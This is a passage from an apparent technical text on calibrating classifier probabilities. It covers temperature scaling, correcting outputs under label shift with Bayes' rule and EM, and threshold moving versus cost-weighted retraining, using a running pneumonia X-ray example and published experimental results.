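Temperature scaling preserves the top class, so it can't undo an error that favours one class. Weighting pneumonia 9 to 1 in the training loss raises the ideal output for the faint shadow from 0.25 to 0.75, which is odds of 3 to 1. Temperature scaling raises those odds to the power 1/T. The result is above 1 for any positive T, so the output can't fall below 0.5. The correct repair is to subtract ln 9 from the gap between the logits instead of dividing the gap by T.

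Platt scaling, an older method for two classes, fits both a factor and an offset, so it could make this repair. Guo and colleagues tried two extensions to many classes. Vector scaling fits a separate factor and offset for each class. Matrix scaling makes each new logit a weighted sum of all the old ones, plus an offset. With 100 classes, that means fitting 10,100 numbers, and they had only 5,000 held-out images. Matrix scaling raised the calibration error of the 110-layer ResNet from 16.53% to 25.49%.

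Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment that preserves the top class for all logits. (They exclude adding the same amount to every logit, which doesn't change the softmax output.) A more flexible correction must therefore be nonlinear or change some predicted labels. They consider preserving the top class an advantage when a classifier is already very accurate. For the network with weighted losses it is a drawback, because the right correction has to change the top class.

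Berta and colleagues describe a case in which one number is enough. Suppose ill and healthy patients are equally common, and the pneumonia logit minus the other logit follows a bell curve in each group. The means are m for the ill and −m for the healthy, and both curves have standard deviation s. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of pneumonia for a patient with a given gap are

(2m / s²) × gap

The true log-odds are a fixed multiple of the network's gap, so dividing the gap by T = s² / (2m) calibrates the outputs completely. If m is 1 and s is 2, the best T is 2. If only 10% of patients are ill, Bayes' rule adds ln(1/9) to the log-odds. Dividing by T can't add a constant, so the method then needs an offset as well, as Berta and colleagues point out.

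Errors can also differ between inputs. Suppose half the X-rays are blurred and half are sharp. The network outputs 0.10 for the blurred ones, whose true rate is 0.25, and a T of 2 would correct this. It outputs 0.20 for the sharp ones, which is already correct. The T with the lowest cross-entropy over both kinds is about 1.54, which raises the output for blurred images to 0.19, still too low, and for sharp ones to 0.29, now too high.

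Temperature scaling also cannot reduce grouping loss, because patients with different risks who share a score still share one after scaling. Berta and colleagues prove more generally that no function of the outputs can reduce refinement error, their name for the loss that remains after the best possible relabelling of the scores. Refinement error includes grouping loss. A one-to-one function such as temperature scaling leaves refinement error unchanged.

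### Choosing when to stop training

If temperature scaling can fix calibration after training but can't improve refinement, training should concentrate on refinement. But developers often measure the loss on held-out data after each pass through the training set and keep the version of the network with the lowest loss. That loss includes calibration error, which can start to rise while the network is still getting better at telling the classes apart, so the developer may stop training too early.

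Berta and colleagues propose keeping the version of a network whose loss is lowest after temperature scaling. They trained two convolutional networks, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet, for 300 passes over each of three image datasets, with ten runs per dataset and 10% of the training images held out. They then scaled every chosen network and compared the two stopping rules on test images.

On CIFAR-100, the new rule lowered the ResNet's average test loss from 1.015 to 0.983 and the WideResNet's from 0.798 to 0.771. Accuracy hardly changed (73.2% and 73.0% for the ResNet), so nearly all the gain was in the probabilities. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet's loss fell from 0.161 to 0.154 and the WideResNet's from 0.123 to 0.120. On the dataset of house numbers, the losses barely changed. Berta and colleagues also tested 196 datasets of tabular data, such as patient records. The new rule helped on most of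 those with at least 10,000 examples, but the results on smaller ones were too noisy to tell.

The gains are modest, about 3% on CIFAR-100, but they are informative about what happens during training, because a version of the network with worse raw probabilities can have better ones after temperature scaling.

### Fitting T to people's answers

The best T also depends on the labels. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026), a preprint, compares a T fitted to one label per example with a T fitted to the spread of people's answers. One dataset has about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. Two others have 100 judgments for each pair of sentences on whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Dogah tested three networks on each dataset.

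In all nine cases, the T fitted to people's answers was between 1.26 and 3.48 times as large as the ordinary T. It also matched those answers better on examples that Dogah had kept out of the fit. It reduced squared error by between 0.002 and 0.134, with an average reduction of 0.003 for photographs and 0.079 for sentences. In the most extreme case, squared error fell from 0.302 to 0.169.

Dogah attributes the difference to an assumption that each input has one certain label, but temperature scaling doesn't need that assumption. If each held-out label were one randomly chosen person's answer, the expected cross-entropy, and therefore the best T, would be the same as with the full distribution of answers. The problem comes from majority votes, which record an answer chosen by 60 out of 100 people as if all 100 had chosen it.

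The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the two fits differ in more than their labels. Dogah chose T for the ordinary labels by cross-entropy and T for the 100-judgment labels by squared error, using different examples for each. The sentence pairs with 100 judgments come from a collection of unusually ambiguous cases, so a larger T might have suited them even with ordinary labels.

### Translating a probability or making one

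After scaling, the output for the X-ray is 0.25, which equals the posterior. On one interpretation, the network already had the right information about this patient but on the wrong scale, and T corrected the scale. On the other, the network supplied only a ranking, and whoever fitted T used new labels to turn that ranking into a probability.

Temperature scaling works only if the network does more than rank cases correctly. Suppose the network gives one group of X-rays odds of illness of 1 to 9 and another group odds of 1 to 81. With T = 2, these become 1 to 3 and 1 to 9, or probabilities of 0.25 and 0.10. If the first group's true rate of illness is 0.25, the ranking is correct whether the second group's rate is 0.10, 0.24 or 0.001, but T = 2 is right for both groups only if it is 0.10. For one T to correct both groups, the network's log-odds must already be in the same proportion as the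 true log-odds, here 1 to 2.

A hospital could test this by fitting T on only the first group and then checking the second. If about 10% of the second group turned out to be ill, that figure could not have come from the first group's labels alone. The network's outputs must also have reflected how much weaker the evidence for pneumonia was in the second group.

Guo and colleagues' results also favour the translation view. When they used vector scaling to fit a separate factor for each class, the factors came out nearly equal, so the error was mostly one of overall scale. They compared temperature scaling with isotonic regression, which with two classes uses only the order of the outputs and takes everything else from the labels. Temperature scaling, which also uses the spacing between outputs, did better on five of the six rows in the table, which suggests that the spacing carries information.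 This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a flexible curve can overfit a small sample, and with many classes the researchers had to fit one curve per class and combine the results. On the film reviews, the only two-class task in the table, isotonic regression did slightly better.

The stopping experiment also fits the translation view. The later versions of the CIFAR-100 networks had learned something about the images that improved their probabilities, but the worse scale of their raw outputs hid the improvement. Nobody has fully explained why a single temperature works so well. Mattei and Loureiro call this question "wide open", because the best correction is generally nonlinear even in very simple cases.

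In favour of the other view, T is nowhere in the frozen network. A network and a copy of it with all the logits doubled give the same labels, and only outside data can show which has the right scale. The person who fits T also makes choices that affect the result. Dogah's comparison shows that the same logits can yield quite different probabilities depending on whose answers count as correct. Mattei and Loureiro mention another way to choose T, by making average confidence equal to accuracy. If some T calibrates the outputs fully, this method and minimising cross-entropy will both find it. If the two methods disagree, no single T does, and the developer has to decide which kind of error to accept.

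It matters less whether T is applied after training or built in than that it is fitted to held-out labels. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) trains networks with a limit on how quickly the logits can change as the input changes. After each pass through the training data, it finds the best T on held-out examples and divides the limit by it, so overconfidence tightens the limit. In the paper's tests, the limit settled at the same value from four different starting points, with a best T of about 1. Such a network needs no rescaling afterwards, but its scale still came from held-out labels. If using held-out labels means that a person made the probability, then a person also made this network's probability, even though its own softmax produces the number.

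The translation view is hardest to defend when the data change. A conversion between two units of length is the same everywhere, so if T only converted units, a value fitted on one dataset should work on another. Guo and colleagues assumed that the held-out and test examples came from the same distribution. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) examines networks that classify linked items, such as research papers connected by citations. The best T changed with the difference between the old data and the new. A formula based on properties of both datasets predicted this value closely, with an average error of 0.11. Separate corrections for each item, fitted on the old data, didn't help because they erred in the same direction as a single T.

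In Dogah's figures for one of the two sentence datasets, the smallest network had a calibration error of 24.1% after scaling with the T fitted on ordinary examples, and 4.1% with a T fitted on other ambiguous examples. This measure compares confidence with how often the network chose the majority answer, so a change in what counts as correct can't be the whole explanation. The two larger networks showed the same pattern. On the other sentence dataset, though, the T fitted on ambiguous examples raised the smallest network's calibration error from 9.1% to 13.0%.

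Neither interpretation fits all of this. On data like those used to fit T, the network supplies more than a ranking, since it gets the relative strength of the evidence roughly right and the labels are needed only to set T. But T depends on both the network and the data, so it may be wrong for a new set of patients. Suppose a second hospital's images are blurrier, and the network needs a T of 3 there. A doctor who kept the first hospital's T of 2 would read a raw output of 0.10 as a risk of 0.25, when the true rate among such patients was 0.32.

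## Correcting the output when class frequencies change

A second hospital might see many more patients with pneumonia than the first. If ill lungs look the same in images from both hospitals, and healthy lungs do too, only the class frequencies differ. Researchers call this prior shift, or label shift. It makes the network's outputs wrong for the second hospital's patients, but if the outputs were posteriors for the first hospital's patients, Bayes' rule gives the exact correction.

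### Replacing one base rate with another

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive the correction as follows. In the original population, the posterior for class k is

old posterior for k = old frequency of k × likelihood of the image in k / overall frequency of the image

The likelihood is how common the image is among examples of class k. In the new population, the class frequency and the overall frequency of the image may both be different, but under prior shift the likelihood stays the same. Dividing the new posterior by the old one therefore cancels it, which leaves

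new posterior for k = old posterior for k × (new frequency of k / old frequency of k) × constant

The constant depends on how common the image is overall in each population. Nobody needs to measure it, because it is the same for every class and the new posteriors must add up to one. To correct the outputs, one multiplies each by the new frequency of its class, divides by the old frequency, and rescales the results to add up to one.

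Suppose half the patients in a new clinic have pneumonia, compared with 10% in the original population. For the X-ray with the faint shadow, the pneumonia output becomes 0.25 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 1.25 and the other output becomes 0.75 × 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.417. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.75 and 0.25. The calculation is easier with odds, because the shadow multiplies the new clinic's even odds by 3, giving 3 to 1.

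A common shortcut divides each output by its class's frequency in the training data but leaves out the new frequencies. *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks* (Buda, Maki and Mazurowski, 2018) uses this shortcut and describes the results as the correct class probabilities. They are correct only where all classes are equally common. The shortcut gives the right answer of 0.75 in the new clinic, but it would also give 0.75 in a clinic where 1% of patients had pneumonia and the posterior would be 0.03.

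The doctor can also change her threshold instead of correcting the outputs. If she would treat patients whose probability of pneumonia is above 0.50, she should treat those in the new clinic whose raw output is above 0.10, because the correction turns 0.10 into 0.50. Silva Filho and colleagues point out that this calculation needs calibrated outputs. Without them, she would have to run a new experiment to find the threshold whenever the frequencies changed.

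### Why this tests the belief reading

A posterior combines a base rate with the evidence in the image, and the formula replaces only the base rate. If 0.25 was the posterior in the original population, about 75% of the new clinic's X-rays with a raw output of 0.25 should show pneumonia, which a hospital can check.

An arbitrary score doesn't support such a prediction. Suppose a network outputs the square of the posterior, which keeps all the X-rays in the same order. The X-ray with the faint shadow then scores about 0.06, and the formula turns this into 0.375, half the true rate in the new clinic. The formula fails because the score contains no base rate that it could remove.

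The formula also requires the base rate reflected in the outputs, which may differ from the rate in the training data. A network trained with pneumonia weighted 9 to 1 gives the same outputs as one trained on resampled data in which half the patients are ill. The old frequency in the formula is therefore 0.5, and the network's output of 0.75 is already right for the new clinic. Someone who used the 10% in the training data would wrongly raise it to 0.96.

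Passing the test can show that an output contains a base rate, but not that it is the posterior for the image, because the network may not have used all the evidence in the image. Under prior shift, the distribution of scores within each class stays the same, so the derivation also works with the score in place of the image. Any output calibrated in the original population will therefore be calibrated in the new one after correction. Even a network that gives every X-ray 0.10 passes, because the formula changes its output to 0.50 and half the new patients are ill.

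Saerens and colleagues tried the correction on three medical datasets. They trained networks on equal numbers of examples from two classes, then tested them on data in which one class made up 20%. Using the true new frequencies in the formula raised accuracy from 67.4% to 78.3% for diabetes, from 68.0% to 79.1% for liver disorders and from 91.3% to 92.6% for breast cancer. The corrected accuracies for diabetes and liver disorders were still below the 80% that would come from giving every patient the more common label. Accuracy also doesn't measure whether the corrected outputs match frequencies in the new population.

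### Estimating the new frequencies from the outputs

A clinic often doesn't know how many of its patients are ill, because it is using the classifier to find out. Saerens and colleagues estimate the new frequencies from the network's outputs on the new patients, without any diagnoses. Their method uses expectation–maximisation (EM), a general procedure for fitting a model when some of the data, here the diagnoses, are missing.

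The method starts with the old frequencies as a first guess at the new ones. It then repeats two steps:

1. Correct every output with the formula, using the current guess.
2. Take the average of the corrected outputs as the next guess.

Suppose half the training patients were ill, and the network gives five new patients outputs of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. The first guess at the new frequency of illness is the old frequency, so the first correction changes nothing. The average of the outputs, 0.58, becomes the second guess, and the second round multiplies each patient's odds of illness by 0.58/0.42, or about 1.38.

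| Patient | Raw output | Output corrected to a frequency of 0.58 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The next guess is 0.62, and the estimate settles at about 0.65 after further rounds. One round isn't enough because the raw outputs still reflect the old base rate, which pulls their average toward 0.5. Five patients are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the calculation is the same for five thousand.

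Each round either raises the likelihood of the new images under the estimated frequencies or leaves it unchanged. Saerens and colleagues warned that the method might stop at a local maximum instead of the best estimate. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) later proved that any local maximum is also the global one, because the log-likelihood is a sum of logarithms of linear functions of the new frequencies and is therefore concave.

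Saerens and colleagues tested the method on artificial data from two equally common classes. When the true frequency of one class in the new data was 10%, the average estimate was 14.7%, and when it was 90%, the estimate was 85.6%. The estimates were slightly too close to the training frequency of 50%. Correcting the outputs with them still raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6% in the first case and from 88.5% to 91.6% in the second. Correcting with the true frequencies would have given 94.0% and 92.0%.

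They also propose a statistical test for whether the frequencies have changed, since an unnecessary correction can slightly lower accuracy. In ten runs at each frequency, the test detected every change and raised no false alarms.

### Estimating them from the labels

The iterative method relies on the outputs being close to posteriors. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a method that doesn't require this. Its example is a network trained in August on chest X-rays, 0.1% of which show pneumonia. In January, the network labels 5% of patients as having pneumonia. The true rate has probably risen, but it may not be 5%, because the network makes mistakes.

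Their method uses a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each label to examples of each true class. Suppose that on held-out X-rays from the original population, a network labels 80% of the ill patients and 10% of the healthy ones as having pneumonia. Under prior shift these two rates stay the same. If the network gives this label to 45% of patients in the new clinic, and f is the share who are ill, then

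0.45 = 0.80 × f + 0.10 × (1 − f)

The solution is f = 0.50. With more classes, each label has its own equation of this kind, and solving them together gives all the new frequencies.

Doubling all the logits wouldn't change any label, so the estimate would stay at 0.50. The method therefore doesn't need calibrated outputs, but the network must label ill and healthy patients differently. More generally, its confusion matrix must be invertible. Every class in the new data must also appear in the training data. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true frequencies as the samples grow, and that their bound on its error is smaller when the classifier separates the classes better.

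Lipton and colleagues found a version of the idea in epidemiology from 1966, and Saerens and colleagues had used the method as the standard procedure to compare with their own iterative method. In the artificial test, where the true frequency was 10%, the standard procedure gave an average estimate of 18.1%, compared with 14.7% for the iterative method.

The confusion-matrix method can recover a new base rate without treating the outputs as probabilities, even from a classifier that returns only "ill" or "healthy". The iterative method's success at estimating frequencies is therefore weak evidence that the outputs are beliefs. Success at correcting each patient's output would be stronger evidence, because a doctor who knows that half the patients are ill still doesn't know what an output of 0.25 means for a particular patient.

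### Calibrating first

The correction can give a very inaccurate probability if the outputs are miscalibrated. The overconfident network doubles the gap between the logits, so it gives the X-ray with the faint shadow 0.10 instead of 0.25. An output of 0.10 corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. Moving to a clinic where half the patients are ill multiplies those odds by 9, which gives even odds and a corrected output of 0.50, although the true probability there is 0.75.

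The formula fails because it replaces only one of the two copies of the old base rate in the output. Doubling the gap squares the odds, so the prior odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 81, and the shadow's factor of 3 becomes 9.

Temperature scaling with T = 2 would repair this output, but only if the hospital applied it before the formula. The formula would then give 0.75. If the hospital applied the formula first, it would get 0.50, and dividing the logits by 2 would not change that because the gap between them would already be zero.

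Alexandari and colleagues based their method on this order, calibrating on held-out data from the original population, then estimating the new frequencies by EM, then correcting the outputs. They found that temperature scaling alone was often not enough, because the average output for a class could still differ from the class's true frequency. The best results came from methods that also fit an offset for each class. One of these combines a single temperature with the offsets, and with two classes it is the same as Platt scaling.

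They tested this on a network that graded photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. In the original data, 73% of the images showed healthy retinas. The table shows how much the correction raised accuracy when the researchers changed that share and used 1,500 images for calibration.

| Calibration before correction | 50% healthy | 90% healthy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 points | 1.6 points |
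| Temperature scaling | 2.7 points | 2.1 points |
| Temperature and class offsets | 4.6 points | 3.7 points |

How the user sets the old frequencies also matters. Alexandari and colleagues advise using the classifier's average output on the original data instead of counting the labels. Suppose 10% of patients in that data have pneumonia, but the average output for pneumonia is 0.15. With 0.10 as the old frequency, the iterative method's next estimate would be 0.15, an apparent increase in pneumonia even if nothing had changed. For the retina images with temperature scaling, using the average output gave a gain of 2.7 points, while counting the labels gave a loss of 65.

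Whether EM or the confusion-matrix method was more accurate also depended on calibration. Alexandari and colleagues measured the squared error in the estimated ratios of new to old class frequency. On CIFAR-100, with large shifts and 10,000 held-out images, the median error without calibration was 1.72 for EM and 0.29 for a refined version of the confusion-matrix method. After calibration with class offsets, it was 0.12 for EM and 0.24 for the confusion-matrix method. With small shifts and the same number of images, the confusion-matrix method was still slightly more accurate.

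These figures compare only the estimates. Lipton and colleagues use their estimates to retrain the network with new class weights, which Alexandari and colleagues did not do.

### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, found much the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, the confusion-matrix method usually gave better estimates than EM when the outputs were uncalibrated, and EM usually did better after calibration with class offsets. They also proposed a method that first counts the labels of the examples the network classifies most confidently, then adds the others one at a time, correcting the output for each with the frequencies found so far. With two kinds of calibration that include class offsets, it beat both older methods on CIFAR-10 and on a set of handwritten digits.

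Better estimates didn't always make the classifier more useful. Under the largest shifts, where some classes almost vanished, correcting the outputs raised accuracy slightly but markedly lowered average recall (the share of each class's examples that the classifier labels correctly, averaged over the classes). Under milder shifts, accuracy hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current methods for adapting a classifier to new class frequencies don't reliably improve it.

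Lower recall doesn't necessarily mean that the corrected probabilities are wrong, however. Suppose an X-ray has a posterior of 0.75 in the original population, and the network moves to a clinic where only 1% of patients have pneumonia. The correct output falls to 0.21, so the top label changes to "no pneumonia", and the classifier misses the patients with such images who are ill. But 79% of patients with these images don't have pneumonia. If missing the other 21% is very harmful, the doctor should follow the cost rule and lower her threshold, rather than go back to a probability that is too high.

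Correction is harder when a model never trained on the task, because there are no training class frequencies to remove. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) studies models that take a text and a list of options and return a probability for each option. One of them, Jev, is a commercial model that its vendor describes as calibrated. In place of training frequencies, the researchers used the average output on a development set as an "implicit prior", and then applied EM.

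This lowered Jev's calibration error under simulated shift by 2.7 percentage points on financial news and 1.8 points on hate speech, the two datasets where its error had been highest before the shift. It had no statistically significant effect on the other three datasets. Recalibrating with labelled examples reduced the error far more. Iqbal and colleagues stress that an average output equal to the implicit prior doesn't make each output a posterior. They also note that the formula only multiplies, so if the model gives the correct option a probability of zero, it stays at zero.

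*Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) warns that adjusting class offsets alone isn't enough, because outputs are miscalibrated even without a shift. An offset can replace the old base rate with the new one, but it doesn't correct overconfidence caused by the scale of the outputs.

The formula fails when new data include a class absent from training, because it would divide by that class's old frequency of zero. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) extends the correction to this case with an EM method. Each round fits a weighted logistic regression that includes the new class, rather than only rescaling the old outputs.

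### When the images change too

All these corrections assume that the mix of images within each class stays the same, but a new scanner could change it. Suppose the scanner produces faint shadows in so many images of healthy lungs that shadows are as common there as in images of lungs with pneumonia. A shadow is then no evidence either way, so the probability of pneumonia given a shadow is the new clinic's base rate of 0.50, but the formula still gives 0.75.

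The hospital may not be able to detect the problem from the new clinic's images alone. In the confusion-matrix example, the network labelled 45% of the new patients as ill, which implied that half of them were. But if only 10% were ill, and the new scanner made the network label 41% of healthy patients as ill instead of 10%, the total would also be 45%. The hospital needs some confirmed diagnoses from the new clinic to tell these cases apart.

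The mix of severe and mild cases can also change. Suppose that, compared with healthy lungs, the faint shadow is twice as common in severe pneumonia and seven times as common in mild pneumonia. If 80% of pneumonia cases in the original population are severe, the shadow is three times as common with pneumonia overall, as in the running example. If 80% of cases in the new clinic are mild, the shadow is six times as common, and the correct probability of pneumonia is 0.86 instead of 0.75.

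*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* proposes handling this sort of change by treating each class as a mixture of unknown subclasses and assuming that only the subclass proportions change. Applying the base-rate formula to mild and severe pneumonia separately then gives 0.86 with the figures above. This method wouldn't help with the scanner unless the old data already contained subclasses that looked like the new images.

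Sometimes the share of ill patients rises and no correction is needed. *Shift Happens* (2021) distinguishes prior shift from covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the posterior for each input doesn't. If a clinic receives patients because another doctor saw something suspicious on their X-rays, more of them will be ill, but an image with the faint shadow still has a posterior of 0.25. Applying the formula would make a correct output wrong. Lipton and colleagues suggest that assuming prior shift is plausible when the class causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. Even then, the way a clinic selects its patients can make that assumption false.

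The prior shift assumption is slightly stricter than necessary. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) shows that, given the true distributions, EM also finds the right class frequencies when inputs become more or less common within each class, as long as the ratio between the classes stays the same for each input. For example, if a scanner made the faint shadow twice as common among both ill and healthy patients, the shadow's factor would stay at 3 and the formula would still give 0.75.

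### Who does the updating

A doctor who learned that half her patients now had pneumonia would raise her estimate for the X-ray from 0.25 to 0.75. The network outputs 0.25 in both clinics because its only input is the image and its weights don't change. Saerens and colleagues state that their procedure recomputes the outputs without modifying the model. The person who applies the formula chooses the new population, judges whether the distribution of images within each class has stayed the same, and updates the estimate. Even if another program did the calculation, the classifier would still output 0.25.

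This counts against reading the output as the network's belief about the patient in front of the doctor. It is easier to defend as an estimate for the original population, where 0.25 remains correct whatever the class frequencies in the new clinic. The entries in a printed table of disease risks also describe the population they came from, and a reader can correct them for a new base rate with the same formula. The correction works because the entries are probabilities, even though the table has no beliefs.

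## Moving the threshold compared with retraining on the costs

A doctor who has a probability for her patient must still consider how harmful each error would be. She can keep the same network and treat patients at a lower output, which is a threshold move. Or the developer can retrain the network with a loss that penalizes missed cases more, which is cost-sensitive retraining. If the network learns the posterior exactly, both methods lead to the same treatment for every patient. If it doesn't, retraining can also change which patients the network can distinguish.

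### The ideal case

If a missed case is as bad as nine false alarms, the cost rule puts the threshold at 0.10. Weighting pneumonia 9 to 1 in training multiplies the odds in the best output by nine, so a posterior of 0.10 becomes an output of 0.5, with higher posteriors above 0.5 and lower ones below. For the X-ray with the faint shadow, the ordinary network outputs 0.25 and the retrained one 0.75. Both are above their thresholds, 0.10 and 0.5, so the doctor treats the patient. For a patient with a 5% risk, the outputs are 0.05 and 0.32, both below their thresholds, and the doctor sends the patient home.

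Elkan proved a general version of this result. Suppose a learning method produces classifiers that act at a probability threshold of s, usually 0.5, and the user wants them to act at t instead. The developer should multiply the number of negative examples, here the healthy X-rays, by

(t / (1 − t)) × ((1 − s) / s)

For t = 0.10 and s = 0.5, this is 1/9, which gives the same balance as weighting pneumonia 9 to 1.

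Elkan nevertheless recommends training on the data as they are and applying the costs to the resulting probabilities. He argues that changing the class balance has little effect on the two kinds of classifier he examined. One kind, which includes naive Bayes, models each class separately, so new class frequencies change only its estimate of the base rate. The other is the decision tree, which sorts inputs by applying a series of tests to them.

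Moving the threshold also requires no retraining when the costs change. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) point out in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* that this helps when a network is too expensive to retrain or when its owner lets users see only its outputs.

With more than two classes, a single threshold isn't enough to make the decision, and the doctor has to compare the expected value of each option. A developer can build this comparison into the loss. Autor and colleagues weight the loss by the entries of a table that gives the value of choosing each label for each true class. They prove that the best output for a label is then its expected value divided by the sum of the expected values of all the labels, so the label with the largest output is the right choice.

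Such a loss can permanently remove information from the output. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of one lung infection, a 10% chance of another and a 40% chance of being healthy. The two infections need the same treatment, so confusing them does no harm. If every harmless label is worth 1 and every harmful one 0, the three labels have expected values of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, and the best output under this loss is 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. A patient with the two infection probabilities swapped would get the same output, so nobody could recover the posterior from it, even using the table.

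Autor and colleagues give a formula for recovering the posterior when the table is an invertible matrix. Ordinary class weights always meet this condition, but the table in the example doesn't. The output still leads to the right treatment here, though it would be inadequate if a new drug worked against only one of the infections.

### Three kinds of X-ray and two groups

The two methods can lead to different decisions when a model can't represent the posterior. Suppose three kinds of X-ray are equally common and have posteriors for pneumonia of 0.01, 0.20 and 0.70. The model can sort them into only two groups and gives every X-ray in a group the same output, so training determines which two kinds are merged.

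The table gives the lowest loss each grouping can achieve, summed over the three kinds. The last column gives the weighted total of errors from the best decisions the doctor could make with that grouping, counting a false alarm as one and a missed case as nine.

| Grouping | Ordinary cross-entropy | Cross-entropy weighted 9 to 1 | Cost of the best decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 with 0.20, and 0.70 alone | 1.28 | 3.77 | 2.09 |
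| 0.01 alone, and 0.20 with 0.70 | 1.43 | 3.68 | 1.19 |

(Merging 0.01 with 0.70 gives a higher loss than either of these, with or without weights.)

Ordinary cross-entropy merges the first two kinds, and the model gives them their average posterior of 0.105. That is just above the doctor's threshold of 0.10, so she treats everyone. Her expected number of false alarms is 0.99 + 0.80 + 0.30 = 2.09. If she raised the threshold and sent the merged group home, she would miss cases at a cost of 9 × (0.01 + 0.20) = 1.89 and still have 0.30 false alarms in the other group, for a total of 2.19. No threshold gives a total below 2.09.

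The model retrained with the 9 to 1 loss merges the last two kinds instead. It outputs about 0.08 for the first kind and 0.88 for the others, so with a cut-off of 0.5 the doctor sends home patients with the first kind and treats the rest. The cost is 0.09 for missed cases and 0.80 + 0.30 for false alarms, or 1.19 in total. She would make the same decisions if she knew all three posteriors. Retraining helped because it separated the X-rays whose posteriors fall on either side of her threshold. Moving the threshold couldn't do this, because the first model gives those X-rays the same output.

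Writing each loss as a weighted sum over decision thresholds, as Buja and colleagues do, shows why the class weights have this effect. On the scale of true probabilities, a weight of nine on pneumonia multiplies cross-entropy's weight on a threshold c by 9 / (1 + 8c), which is 5 at a threshold of 0.10 and 1.8 at 0.50. The weighted loss therefore puts relatively more emphasis on separating low risks than ordinary cross-entropy does.

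Some learning methods form the same groups whatever the costs. A decision tree chooses each question by how well the answers separate the classes. One measure of this separation uses the square root of p(1 − p), where p is the share of ill patients in a group. Weighted by its size, each group adds the square root of (number ill × number healthy) to the total. If every ill patient counts nine times, every group's contribution triples, so the ranking of the questions stays the same. Elkan proves that class frequencies don't affect this measure but generally do affect related ones, though he expects the effect to be small.

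With three kinds of X-ray, a tree that used the square-root measure and could split only once would merge the first two kinds with or without the weights, at a cost of 2.09. The insensitivity that Elkan recommends would be a disadvantage here. He does not recommend it for pruning, the step that removes branches from a finished tree. When one class is rare, a common pruning method often reduces the tree to a single label, and the resulting tree is useless if missing the rare class has a high cost.

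### Weighted training on X-rays and photographs

The three-kind example shows what retraining could achieve if training always found the best model. Autor and colleagues tested retraining in practice and found that it made predictions worse. They compared weighted training, in which the loss counted one class 99 times as heavily as each of the others, with ex post weighting. In ex post weighting, the network learned from ordinary cross-entropy, and the researchers then applied the weights to its outputs with the formula for class weights. They judged both by the weighted loss on test images.

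They used a 121-layer convolutional network for 91,324 chest X-rays with a single label each, and a Vision Transformer for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained each network five times, and the table gives the averages. Classification utility credits each correct label with the weight of its class, so higher is better.

| Class with the extra weight | Weighted loss, weighted training | Weighted loss, ex post weighting | Utility, weighted training | Utility, ex post weighting |
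|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (hazy patches in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Ex post weighting trains networks without the weights, but in every task its average weighted loss was lower than that of networks trained to minimise that loss, by 7% for pneumonia and 27% for cats. Its worst run also beat the best run of weighted training in every task except infiltration.

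This couldn't happen if training were perfect. Applying class weights after training is the same as adding a constant to each logit, and a network can learn those constants in its last layer, so weighted training could have found a network at least as good as the adjusted one. The experiments used limited data and an imperfect search, so they don't contradict the three-kind example, which assumes the best model of a given size.

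Autor and colleagues explain the failure by dividing training into learning about the image and choosing an output given what the network has learned. The cost weights give the right incentive for choosing but can weaken the incentive for learning. With two classes and a 99 to 1 weight, the best outputs for posteriors of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 are 0.971, 0.990 and 0.997. Because all three are close to 1, learning more about the patient hardly changes the output or the loss over most of the range, which leaves only a weak gradient for training.

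Suppose two equally common kinds of image have posteriors of 0.20 and 0.70, and a network gives both the same output. Learning to tell them apart would lower ordinary cross-entropy by 0.133, but would lower the 99 to 1 loss by only 0.006 if we scale the two weights to average one. According to Autor and colleagues, multiplying both weights by a larger number wouldn't solve the problem, because developers would have to take smaller training steps to compensate.

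This account fits the photographs better than the pneumonia X-rays. With the weights scaled the same way, the 99 to 1 loss rewards telling images apart less than ordinary cross-entropy does when their posteriors are above 1%, but more when they are below it. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that the incentive to learn can be stronger at extreme probabilities. Only about 0.3% of their training X-rays show pneumonia, so at least 70% must have a posterior below 1%. The flattening may not outweigh the stronger incentive for all these images.

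Sampling noise may be a simpler explanation. About 190 of the roughly 64,000 training X-rays show pneumonia, and the 99 to 1 weighting gives them nearly a quarter of the total weight. The weighted dataset is equivalent to only about 3,500 equally weighted images by a standard formula (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights), so the network's fit depends heavily on the peculiarities of a few patients.

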